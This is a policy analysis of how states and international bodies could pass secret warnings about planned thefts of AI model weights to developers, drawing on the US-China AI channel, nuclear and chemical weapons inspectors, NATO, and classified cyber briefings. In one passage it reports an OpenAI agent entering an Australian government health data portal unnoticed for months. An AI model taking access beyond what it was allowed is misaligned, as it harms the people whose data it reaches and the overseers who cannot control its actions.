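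In late September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither government explained much about how the channel would work. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify an alert, or what information the two sides would exchange.

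It is unclear whether the channel is working. In 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report from early October, former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said he understood that it had already begun operating. But on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

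Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether it took place.

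In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. He expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

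An incident in Australia supports Triolo's point about reporting. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australian authorities by email on 10 September, according to 央视新闻. A hotline between Washington and Canberra would have made no difference before August, because neither government knew what had happened. After OpenAI noticed, the hotline could have helped only if the company had told the US government first.

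The US-China channel would also carry a different kind of warning from the one in the test case. Bessent described alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models, which a government can report without exposing a spy. A tip about a planned theft may come from an informant whom the other government would like to find. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, and they have not publicly committed to anything on that. So the channel is some evidence that rivals will agree to report accidents, but it does not show that they would share secret intelligence to protect each other's companies.

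### Warning the developers in B and C

Leaving each government to warn its own firms works best for the developer in B. On the first day, A could send B a Secret version of the report, marked for release to B, with permission to brief the developer's security staff. B's officials could brief them on the second day if someone at the developer already had a clearance or B allowed a one-time read-in. The developer would then have eight days to act and would hear the warning from people it knew.

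C has no security agreement with A, so A could send C's cyber agency only the unclassified notice, which it could just as easily send directly to the developer. Going through C's government may make the notice more credible, but it also adds a delay, and C's officials might not pass the notice on.

If B has an agreement with C, B could, with A's consent, pass on a version of the report in its own name. This would partly disguise the source, since C would not know the report had come from A. But B would be vouching for intelligence it could not check, and C might ask questions that B could answer only by asking A.

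All of these routes fail if C's government is behind the theft, or wants a copy of the weights that the thieves take from A. A would then be giving its warning to the attacker. Supporters can reply that a state should not share intelligence with a hostile government in any case, but withholding the warning protects the informant while leaving C's developer exposed.

### Companies with more than one government

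A rule that each government warns the firms on its soil assumes that each firm operates in one country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Another developer might employ its researchers in B, keep its login system in A and store its weights on rented computers in a third country. If B briefs the laboratory, a cleared manager there may not be allowed to warn the colleague in A who can block the stolen accounts.

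The two governments could agree on one text and brief both offices on the same day. Better still, they could find out beforehand where the people who control the logins and the weights work, and send the warning there first. Political pressure may keep more of American companies' weights in the United States. KJZZ reports that in November Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the country. But the employees whose logins thieves want could still be anywhere.

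B's government may also hesitate to give secrets to a company that answers to foreign shareholders. The United States has remedies that vary in strictness. A board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough for a minority investor without a board seat. An owner with real control may have to accept a special security agreement, under which cleared American directors oversee secret work while the owner keeps a voice in the business. The strictest arrangements are a proxy agreement and a voting trust, in which the foreign owner hands most of its control to cleared American citizens.

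Under a special security agreement, a company normally also needs a finding that its access serves the national interest before it can see the most sensitive material, including Top Secret. Since 2020 the United States has waived this finding for certain companies with British, Canadian or Australian owners. Ownership by a close ally makes access easier, but none of these arrangements can be set up during a ten-day emergency. A foreign-owned developer that had not prepared would get only the unclassified notice, while a domestic rival heard the full briefing.

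### When a government keeps the warning to itself

A government that receives a warning might not pass it on. Its police may want to watch the thieves and arrest them in the act. Its intelligence service may hope to use the security weakness described in the warning against someone else. Officials may favor a national champion over the foreign-owned company in danger, or may not know whom to call.

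Governments have withheld information about security risks even from domestic companies. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows for more than five years, and told the company only after hackers had obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Many of those computers did not have the fix installed. A flaw that an agency wants to exploit differs from a tip about a planned theft, but in both cases officials have to weigh a company's safety against an intelligence advantage.

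A could give B a deadline for passing on the warning. If B did not confirm within 48 hours that it had warned the developer, A would send the company an unclassified notice itself. Some services already have the legal power to do this. Britain, for example, amended GCHQ's powers in 2016 to cover advice to people and organisations abroad. B might resent the arrangement and could send a false confirmation. To guard against a false confirmation, A could ask for a short acknowledgement from the developer's own head of security and check it with one telephone call.

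## The case for an international body that can hold states' secrets

Without a security agreement between states A and C, the developer in C will get a warning only if officials in A decide to write an unclassified notice and know whom to call. Supporters of an alert body, an international organisation that would warn of AI emergencies, want to give such companies a more dependable source of warnings. A would give the body its report under rules A had accepted in advance. The body's staff would read and assess the report, then warn all three developers on the same day.

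An alert body could also combine secrets that states will not show each other. Suppose A knows about the stolen logins, while a fourth state has seen the same group renting servers large enough to hold model weights. Neither would tell the other, but both might tell an organisation that kept each state's report from the other. A warning from that organisation would help to hide which state had the informant. It might also be more persuasive in C than a telephone call from a foreign spy agency. A relay like the one in the health regulations can only pass on what each state agrees to release, whereas an alert body could also base its warnings on reports it keeps secret.

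All of this requires states to trust an organisation with their secrets. Several organisations already hold such secrets, and their experience shows how much states trust them.

### How nuclear inspectors receive intelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of its confidential information comes from the states it inspects, which tell it what their plants contain. Its basic secrecy rule, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), bars staff from disclosing commercial secrets or other confidential information they learn through inspections, except to the director general and to colleagues whom the director general has authorised because their duties require it. This is a need-to-know rule, and it does not mention government clearances.

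States also give the IAEA intelligence about one another. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) traces the agency's growing reliance on this intelligence to the end of the 1991 Gulf War, which revealed that Iraq had hidden a huge weapons programme from inspectors. A former IAEA official describes the procedure for Iraq in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American national laboratory. A state's diplomats in Vienna gave the information to the agency's leadership, which briefed only the inspectors who needed it. Someone then had to turn material that might reveal a source into something the right people could act on.

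The IAEA received much of this intelligence because it had asked for it. Inspectors found a gap in Iraq's declarations and went to the states that had satellites or spies. If developers reported odd logins to an alert body, it could likewise ask an intelligence service about them, but it would then reveal to the service which companies had a problem.

### The North Korean inspection request of 1993

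North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and sites in May 1992, and inspectors soon found inconsistencies. Hans Blix, the director general, explained them in a statement to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). Separating plutonium from used fuel also produces waste, and laboratories can tell whether samples of the two match. The samples from North Korea did not, which implied that it had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the analysis suggested it had done so several times.

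The inspectors learned where to look from satellite pictures, because the samples could not show them. The Acronym Institute notes that the pictures came from the United States. They pointed to two places in the Yongbyon nuclear complex. One was a building that IAEA officials had visited in September 1992, when they were told it had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that suggested a nuclear waste store. At the other place, pictures from that autumn showed a probable waste site being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. The agency recognised the layout from a similar waste site near Baghdad.

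On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. Blix then took the dispute to the agency's board, which has 35 member states and met in closed session later that month. The agency's own experts, rather than American officials, set out the discrepancies and showed the pictures. Michael Wilson, who represented Australia, recalled in an IAEA volume of reminiscences that the board had never used such intelligence before and that the pictures "tipped the scales decisively". A former IAEA official gives a similar account in the PNNL interviews. On 25 February, without a vote and with China's tacit support, the board called on North Korea to open the sites.

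North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found it in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council (IAEA, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1993). The agency offered to protect any military secrets at the two sites it wanted to inspect, according to an IAEA paper for its general conference. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply (United Nations, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1993), but North Korea still gave no access. In October 1994 it reached an agreement with the United States that postponed the inspection by up to five years. Wilson notes that neither the IAEA nor its board took part in the negotiations.

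*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a 2026 article, argues that the system did its job, because it exposed the violation and was not designed to force a state to comply. That defence fits an alert body well, since the body would only need to find and report dangers, and the developers themselves would act on the warnings.

Still, this case is more favorable to the idea than a stolen-weights plot would be. The United States wanted North Korea inspected, so it had a reason to share its intelligence. The source was a satellite, so sharing the pictures put no informant at risk of arrest. The IAEA could compare the pictures with its own laboratory results, while an alert body might have only A's word. The process was also slow, taking 51 days from the request for an inspection to the finding of a breach.

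States under suspicion resent how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles secret information. North Korea objected that the agency had used American information. Iran complained in 2005 and again in 2020 about how the agency protected confidential information. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, claims that almost all the IAEA board's findings of non-compliance have been based on information from third parties, and that member states do not understand or trust the way the agency handles it. A warning to an AI developer would provoke less resentment, because it need not accuse any state and a mistake would lead to a week of login resets rather than sanctions.

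The IAEA also became less dependent on governments for satellite images. Wilson writes that some governments had feared it would rely too heavily on Washington, yet its board refused to pay for extra staff to collect and assess intelligence. In 1993 and 1994 the IAEA's advisers recommended that it study buying satellite images commercially, according to *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*. The agency received its first high-resolution commercial image at the end of 1999.

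### Secrecy rules and penalties at the chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has more detailed secrecy rules, because its inspectors enter commercial plants whose owners worry about industrial spies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state receiving an inspection may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the OPCW to classify information by criteria that it applies uniformly.

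The OPCW (2008) uses three levels of classification, in rising order of sensitivity: OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected and OPCW Highly Protected. Officials choose a level by judging how much harm a leak could do, to a company as well as to a state, and how much advantage it could give the recipient. An alert body could apply the same test to a description of how a developer guards its weights, which might be very useful to a thief even if no government had classified it.

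The treaty lets the OPCW publish general information about how states are carrying it out, and release information about a particular state with that state's express consent. The OPCW can release anything else only through agreed procedures, which the OPCW (2017) revised along with its guidelines on classification and breaches of confidentiality.

Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If somebody appears to have leaked information, the director-general must investigate and can discipline them. Only a state can imprison them, and international staff normally have immunity from national courts. The director-general can waive that immunity after a serious breach, but a national court must then have jurisdiction over the offence. Before the treaty took effect, a working group of the OPCW Preparatory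 Commission was still recommending that states study this question.

The penalties would only partly reassure an AI developer. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for a breach by its staff, so a company whose secrets leaked could not recover its losses from it.

Outsiders are a danger as well. In April 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them parked beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in their car for breaking into its wireless network. Russia denied the accusation. An alert body that held informants' reports would be an even more attractive target, so A would have to trust its computers as well as its staff.

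### Home-state clearances at NATO and the European Union

The IAEA and the OPCW mainly protect information that states disclose about themselves. NATO and the European Union routinely handle ordinary military and diplomatic secrets, and each has its own four-level classification system.

| Effect of a leak | NATO | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally grave damage | COSMIC TOP SECRET | TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET |
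| Serious damage | NATO SECRET | SECRET UE/EU SECRET |
| Damage | NATO CONFIDENTIAL | CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL |
| Disadvantage to the organisation or its members | NATO RESTRICTED | RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED |

Neither NATO nor the EU runs its own background investigations. A German who takes a job at NATO headquarters needs a clearance from the German authorities. NATO accepts that clearance and then decides which documents her work requires. To hold NATO or EU material marked Confidential or Secret, a company needs a facility clearance, which the security authority of the state where it is located issues after checking the company. The state that supplied a document keeps originator control, so NATO cannot pass it to a company without that state's consent.

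The system therefore depends on how well each member vets its own people. In 2009 an Estonian court sentenced Herman Simm to twelve and a half years in prison for treason. He had been head of security at Estonia's defence ministry, responsible for protecting NATO secrets, and had been passing them to Russia. Other members had no practical way to vet him themselves.

States may not share intelligence with an international body even if it can store it securely. The EU's intelligence analysis centre has no spies of its own and relies on what national services choose to send. Even among allies, services send their most sensitive reports to a few partners rather than to a whole organisation. An alert body whose members included rivals would probably receive less intelligence.

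NATO offers a useful precedent for contact with industry. Since 2014 its cyber agency has signed agreements with technology companies to exchange technical information about threats. An alert body could sign similar agreements with developers and cloud providers before an emergency, including the names of people it could call at night.

### Sensors that need no state's secrets

The organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoids most of these difficulties by collecting its own evidence. Its planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of them already working. The stations record tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactivity. A data centre in Vienna analyses the recordings and sends them to all member states, which decide for themselves whether a test has taken place.

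The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty has never entered into force. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the organisation that runs the network also began sending its data to tsunami warning centres. Rival governments can use the same recordings because none of them has to reveal a secret to get them.

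An AI alert body could build something similar from decoy servers that resemble stores of model weights and records of suspicious logins that developers agreed to send. If the same internet addresses probed developers in A, B and C, the body would notice without help from an intelligence service, but only after the thieves had started. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground on other continents, a plan that five people discuss in a room leaves nothing for a sensor to record. The network would therefore be most useful for confirming a tip, as the IAEA's samples supported the satellite pictures.

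### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began looking for Iraq's banned weapons in 1991. Like the IAEA, it received intelligence from member states. It then went further than the IAEA by helping to collect intelligence, because the Iraqi security services that hid weapons from the inspectors also protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used the inspectors' work for its own purposes.

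Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that the Clinton administration had confirmed supplying reconnaissance photographs and installing equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages, both at UNSCOM's request. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials also acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors, but called it a by-product of their mission. Gellman (1999) quoted a 1996 memo in which Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, complained that UNSCOM had undertaken three "special collection missions" that year and had not obtained the data.

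Accounts differ on who controlled the eavesdropping. Ekeus said the inspectors had run it. Scott Ritter, a former team leader, said they ran it until March 1998, when the United States took over, according to a Boston Globe article reposted by the Global Policy Forum. The purpose of the eavesdropping is also disputed. Advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told Gellman that Annan was convinced Washington had used the operation to penetrate the security apparatus around Saddam. American officials denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. Newspapers also reported that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

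The most damaging allegation came in March 1999. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts a Washington Post report that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's video equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications, without the inspectors' knowledge. The White House and the State Department would not comment on it directly. Annan, Ekeus and Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, denied knowing of such an operation. After the January reports, Butler had told Riley it was "theoretically tenable" that someone had diverted UNSCOM's work to other purposes, but said he had no knowledge of it.

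The spying reports did not end the inspections by themselves. Iraq had blocked inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors had left before the December strikes. Arms Control Association's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* attributes the commission's apparent demise to Iraq's refusal to disarm and to divisions in the Security Council. But the reports made a return much harder. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites diplomats who said the reports were reducing any chance that the inspection system would survive. In December 1999 the Council adopted a resolution on a successor, UNMOVIC (United Nations, 1999). Britain's official Iraq Inquiry later found that the decision to replace UNSCOM reflected allegations of bias and of spying for western agencies (*Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*).

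UNMOVIC recruited its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. States could give it intelligence but could not expect any in return. A panel that reported to the UN Security Council in March 1999 had recommended this one-way flow, though it allowed inspectors to talk to the suppliers of intelligence to clarify a report. It also observed that states would share more if they trusted the organisation's security.

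An alert body would need the one-way rule even more than UNMOVIC did, because developers would be sending it records of their own weaknesses. But the rule could discourage intelligence services from sharing, since they often do so in the hope of receiving something in return. If A's service asked to see the login records from B's developer before handing over its report, the body would have to refuse, and A might then withhold the report.

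### What the AI proposals say about secrets

Proposals for international AI institutions have focused much more on testing models and setting standards than on secret warnings. In an interim report of December 2023, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI listed coordinating emergency responses among the functions the world might need. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend creating an international AI agency. Neither report explains how such an agency would receive classified intelligence. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but gave neither an emergency role.

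Scientists from China and western countries came closer to the idea in September 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice. They called for emergency preparedness agreements and for a body to bring together national AI safety authorities, which would handle incident reports, agree on warning signs that should trigger action and prepare contingency plans. Their statement does not cover secrets, perhaps because they were thinking of accidents that developers would report rather than thefts that spies would discover.

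The coalition that Zelikow and colleagues favour and Hersman's network of national centres would each keep secrets within a smaller group, and either could warn a developer in B before one in C.

The clearest provision for classified input is in a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. One division of the treaty's technical body would receive intelligence that member states had gathered, and would have to protect state and commercial secrets. It would use that intelligence to catch states or companies that broke the treaty, so the draft would need another procedure for warning developers about thieves.

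### Rivals, readers and telephone calls

A would have some reason to give an alert body its report about the stolen logins, because the thieves could copy a model in C and use it against A. States might therefore plausibly share some warnings even with an organisation that included their rivals, but they would choose those warnings selfishly. A might report criminals and a rival's hackers but not a theft that its own intelligence service was planning. The body would receive an uneven set of tips and could not treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety.

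Staffing looks harder, because an international organisation has no police files and little power to investigate an applicant's past. It would have to rely on home-state clearances, as NATO does, and those would not reassure A about an analyst from a rival state. A could instead choose which of the body's staff read its reports, and other states could do the same for theirs. This would protect the informant better, but if A chose only people from friendly countries, it would in effect be sharing only with its existing partners. A director from elsewhere might also have to approve a warning without seeing the evidence for it, and analysts would struggle to combine reports if no one was allowed to read all of them.

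Briefing companies would be easier to arrange. The IAEA and the OPCW work mainly through governments, but states joining an alert body could agree to let it contact developers on their territory directly. If C had agreed to this, the body could send an unclassified notice to uncleared staff at developers in C without waiting for C's officials.

In the test case, A might give two approved readers a version of its report on the first day, without the details that pointed to the informant. They could ask A how confident it was and look for matching logins in the records that developers had already sent. On the second day, the body could send the security teams in A, B and C a warning with the same wording. The developer in C would have eight days to act, more than any government had promised it. A would still have to trust two foreign analysts it had not vetted itself, on the first day, with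 a report that could get its informant killed if it leaked.

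## Does a company need the secret itself in order to act?

Supporters of clearances think a head of security will not halt expensive work just because a stranger says to. Supporters of removing the secrets from warnings think a company only needs to know what to protect and by when. A simple rule that weather forecasters use for such decisions helps show when each side is right.

### The cost-loss rule

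Suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard overnight for C dollars, and a frost would destroy a crop worth L dollars. If the probability of frost is p, a grower who does nothing loses pL on average, while one who heats the orchard pays C whatever the weather. Over many nights, heating is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, which is the same as:

p > C/L

Suppose that in the test case, resetting the logins would cost the developer $2 million in lost work and a theft of its weights would cost it $100 million. The developer should reset the logins if it thinks the chance of a theft is above 2 per cent.

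A public advisory that thieves sometimes use stolen logins might lead the developer to put the chance of a theft in the next two weeks at 0.5 per cent. Its expected loss is then $500,000, so it would be reasonable not to spend $2 million. After a private notice that thieves may try to copy its weights within two weeks, the developer might put the risk at 20 per cent, ten times the threshold, even allowing for a good chance that the official is wrong.

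Knowing the source helps the developer judge how far to trust the notice. Suppose the service is equally likely to have a proven informant, which would raise the estimated risk to 36 per cent, or to have picked up a rumour, which would lower it to 4 per cent. The developer should reset the logins in either case, so knowing the source has no value for this decision.

The source matters more when protection is expensive. If the only effective defence were to disconnect the servers and stop training for ten days, at a cost of $30 million, the threshold would be 30 per cent.

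| What the developer has heard | Chance of theft | Expected loss if it does nothing | Worth a $2 million reset? | Worth a $30 million shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | 0.5% | $0.5 million | No | No |
| Private notice | 20% | $20 million | Yes | No |
| Private notice, and the source is a proven informant | 36% | $36 million | Yes | Yes |
| Private notice, and the source is a rumour | 4% | $4 million | Yes | No |

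With only the private notice, the developer would keep training and face an expected loss of $20 million. If it could learn the source first, it would pay $30 million for a shutdown half the time and face an expected loss of $4 million the other half. That averages $17 million, so knowing the source would be worth $3 million to it.

These calculations assume that the defence always works. If a reset stopped only half of all thefts, the threshold for a reset would double to 4 per cent. The calculations also count only the developer's own losses. If a theft would cost society $1 billion, the public would want the developer to reset its logins at any risk above 0.2 per cent. The risk after the public advisory is above that level. Telling the developer who the informant is would not make it care about other people's losses, so the government would have to share the cost or require the reset by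 law.

People also ignore warnings they ought to follow. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate, q, which is the probability that someone who receives a warning acts on it. The expected cost after a warning is then:

qC + (1 − q)pL

At a 20 per cent risk, a developer with a 50 per cent chance of acting on the notice has an expected cost of $11 million. If a classified briefing raised the chance of action to 90 per cent, the expected cost would fall to $3.8 million. This is a much better argument for briefings than the value a perfectly rational company would get from knowing the source. But officials might achieve the same result by sending someone the company trusts or by recommending a specific step with a deadline. The argument for briefings therefore depends on whether companies that hear the secret act more often than companies that receive a good unclassified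 notice.

### Bank executives and the Iranian attacks

Starting in September 2012, attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic until customers could not use them. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility, and US intelligence linked it to Iran, according to SecurityWeek. The attacks typically hit a handful of the biggest banks each week.

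In April 2013 the FBI brought bank security officers and others to more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference. Carrier Management (2013) reports that scores of executives received temporary clearances and that the subject was "who was behind the keyboards". Dark Reading's *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* (2013) says the clearances lasted one day. So the FBI was able to brief an industry across the country at short notice without waiting for ordinary clearances.

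But the banks had been under attack for about seven months. They knew who the targets were and how the attacks worked, and a bank filters unwanted traffic much the same way whether it comes from Iran or from criminals. The FBI and DHS also distributed more than 100,000 internet addresses of infected computers used in the attacks, which a bank could block without a clearance. The secret part of the briefing was mainly the attackers' identity, which the Justice Department made public in 2016 when it charged seven Iranians.

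Knowing who the attacker was could still have helped with larger decisions. A bank that expects a government to keep attacking for years has more reason to pay for extra network capacity than one that expects hackers to lose interest. It is unclear whether any bank changed its plans because of the briefing. The attacks faded in the following weeks, but the attackers may have stopped for unrelated reasons.

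The FBI also stood to gain information. Richard McFeely, the senior official who described the briefing, urged the executives to share data about attacks on their banks, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI Enlists US Bank’s Help To Head Off Iranian Cyber Attacks* (2013). A classified briefing can persuade a company to talk to the government even if it does little to improve the company's defences.

Some evidence suggests that a briefing can change an executive's mind. Richard Bejtlich, then chief security officer of Mandiant, said in 2012 that a briefing from the NSA's director had been life-changing for one chief executive he knew, though the executive ought to have known about the threat already. This is a single anecdote from someone whose company sold security services, but it fits the idea that briefings work by making companies more likely to comply.

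### The warnings of 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Biden administration published much of what its intelligence agencies believed about Russia's plan. Fortune (2022) reports that publishing it did not prevent the invasion but that the White House was widely credited with winning over reluctant allies.

Sharing secret intelligence with a company may not persuade it to comply, because people with access to such intelligence don't always believe it. They are especially likely to doubt it if they remember the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. American officials briefed NATO governments privately in November 2021, but some French and German officials still doubted that Russia would attack, even though they had clearances and had heard more than the public did.

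Officials were also warning companies about Russian cyberattacks. On 18 February, Anne Neuberger, the White House's senior cybersecurity official, said agencies had gone to "unprecedented and extraordinary lengths" to share sensitive information with infrastructure companies and give them specific steps to take. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022) shows that preparations had begun the previous November, but officials still knew of no specific or credible cyber threat to the United States.

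The warning became more specific in March. International Business Times' *White House Warns U.S. Companies About 'Preparatory' Russian Hacking* reports that officials had seen "preparatory" Russian activity aimed at numerous American companies and gave classified briefings to hundreds that Russia might target. A week after those briefings, on 21 March, Joe Biden and Neuberger warned the public. Neuberger said an attack was not certain. Michigan Public (2022) reports that she urged companies to require a second proof of identity at login, fix known flaws, back up data, run drills and contact the authorities before anything happened.

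The briefed companies therefore had a head start of about a week on everyone else. They may also have learned that they were likely targets, which can raise a company's estimate of the probability of an attack above the threshold. But Neuberger's public list would have been sensible advice for them too, and they could have followed all of it without knowing a source. It is unclear how many of the briefed companies used the extra week. The United States did not suffer the wave of destructive attacks that officials feared, but Russia may have chosen not to launch one.

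### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two groups of Chinese hackers are a better test, because they were already inside companies' networks when the warnings went out. The five-country advisory on Volt Typhoon in May 2023 listed commands the hackers used, so that any company could search for them. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and the agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict.

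A company can miss an intrusion even after a general advisory, as a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, did. Volt Typhoon was in its network for more than 300 days in 2023, including the months after the advisory came out. The utility learned of the intrusion in November, when the FBI called its manager, who suspected a scam and checked that the caller was genuine. FBI and CISA staff then visited, and the utility worked with them and a security company to remove the hackers and change its network.

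The manager needed to know that his own utility was a victim and that the warning really came from the FBI. He did not need the intelligence that had led the FBI to him. Littleton is only one case, and a call about hackers already in the network is easier to check than a tip about a future theft. Still, the case supports the worked example, in which naming the target makes most of the difference.

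Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies, and in some cases reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. American newspapers revealed the campaign in the autumn of 2024. On 22 November the White House met telecommunications executives to share intelligence, and in early December American, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies published advice on finding the hackers and securing networks. Neuberger said then that the hackers had breached at least eight American companies. On 27 December she said officials had identified a ninth victim after giving companies guidance on hunting for the intruders. AT&T and Verizon said around then that they had contained or removed the hackers.

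The ninth victim's case favours unclassified advice, because the guidance helped reveal an intrusion that had gone unnoticed. But the November meeting may have persuaded executives to take the search seriously, and it came too close to the guidance for outsiders to separate their effects. Some of the remedies were also very expensive. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that companies might have to replace thousands of pieces of old equipment. A classified briefing is more useful to an executive deciding whether to spend that much than to an engineer deciding whether to change a password.

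### When secret indicators told companies nothing new

People in industry often complain that classified briefings contain only information that companies could have read in the press or bought from a security firm. This complaint is hard to check because attendees are not allowed to publish what they heard. Threat indicators are easier to evaluate because a company can count how many attacks they help it detect.

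In a 2011 Pentagon trial of this kind, internet providers used secret indicators from the NSA to screen traffic for a group of defence contractors. Carnegie Mellon University researchers who reviewed the trial for the Pentagon found that only two of 52 incidents of malicious activity were detected through NSA data that the companies did not already have. This suggests that the secret data added little to what experienced targets with good defences already knew, although those two incidents could have been the most serious of the 52.

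The government later offered a similar service, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, to infrastructure companies. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) reports that only about 15 organisations were taking part in October 2022. The DHS inspector general's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that CISA used the service to share 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of companies in 2023. CISA closed the service that December and shared no classified indicators in 2024. It had concluded that the indicators cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted".

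That is the closest thing to an official judgment of how useful secrets are to companies, and it is unfavorable. But it applies to indicators, which machines compare with network traffic. A person who hears a briefing can ask questions and change a company's plans, and CISA continued to hold classified briefings.

### What the auditors found

For its 2023 review, GAO, Congress's investigative office, interviewed 14 federal agencies, two information sharing centres, four industry councils and a council of state and local governments. It asked all 21 organisations open questions about what helped or hindered the sharing of cyber threat information, sorted the answers into categories and reported the categories that at least seven organisations had raised.

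| Problem | Federal agencies (of 14) | Other organisations (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 |
| Late sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Limited voluntary sharing by companies | 9 | 0 |
| Information that companies cannot act on | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

The evidence in the first row of the table can support either side. Transport officials said that only companies with cleared staff can attend other agencies' classified briefings, which is an argument for clearing more people or for declassifying more information. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) described a problem that clearances for company staff would not solve. Intelligence reports often hide the names of American companies to protect privacy, so TSA officials had trouble finding out which transport companies hackers had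 targeted and could not warn the ones they were unable to identify.

An industry council told GAO that government information could be vague and that companies wanted specific details, such as indicators, and advice on how to use them. Another complaint was about an FBI notice, issued in March 2022, on attacks against election officials the previous October. A company that receives a warning five months late gains little from knowing its source. But GAO chose its 21 organisations deliberately, so the results do not represent infrastructure companies as a whole, and naming a problem in an interview does not show how much harm it did.

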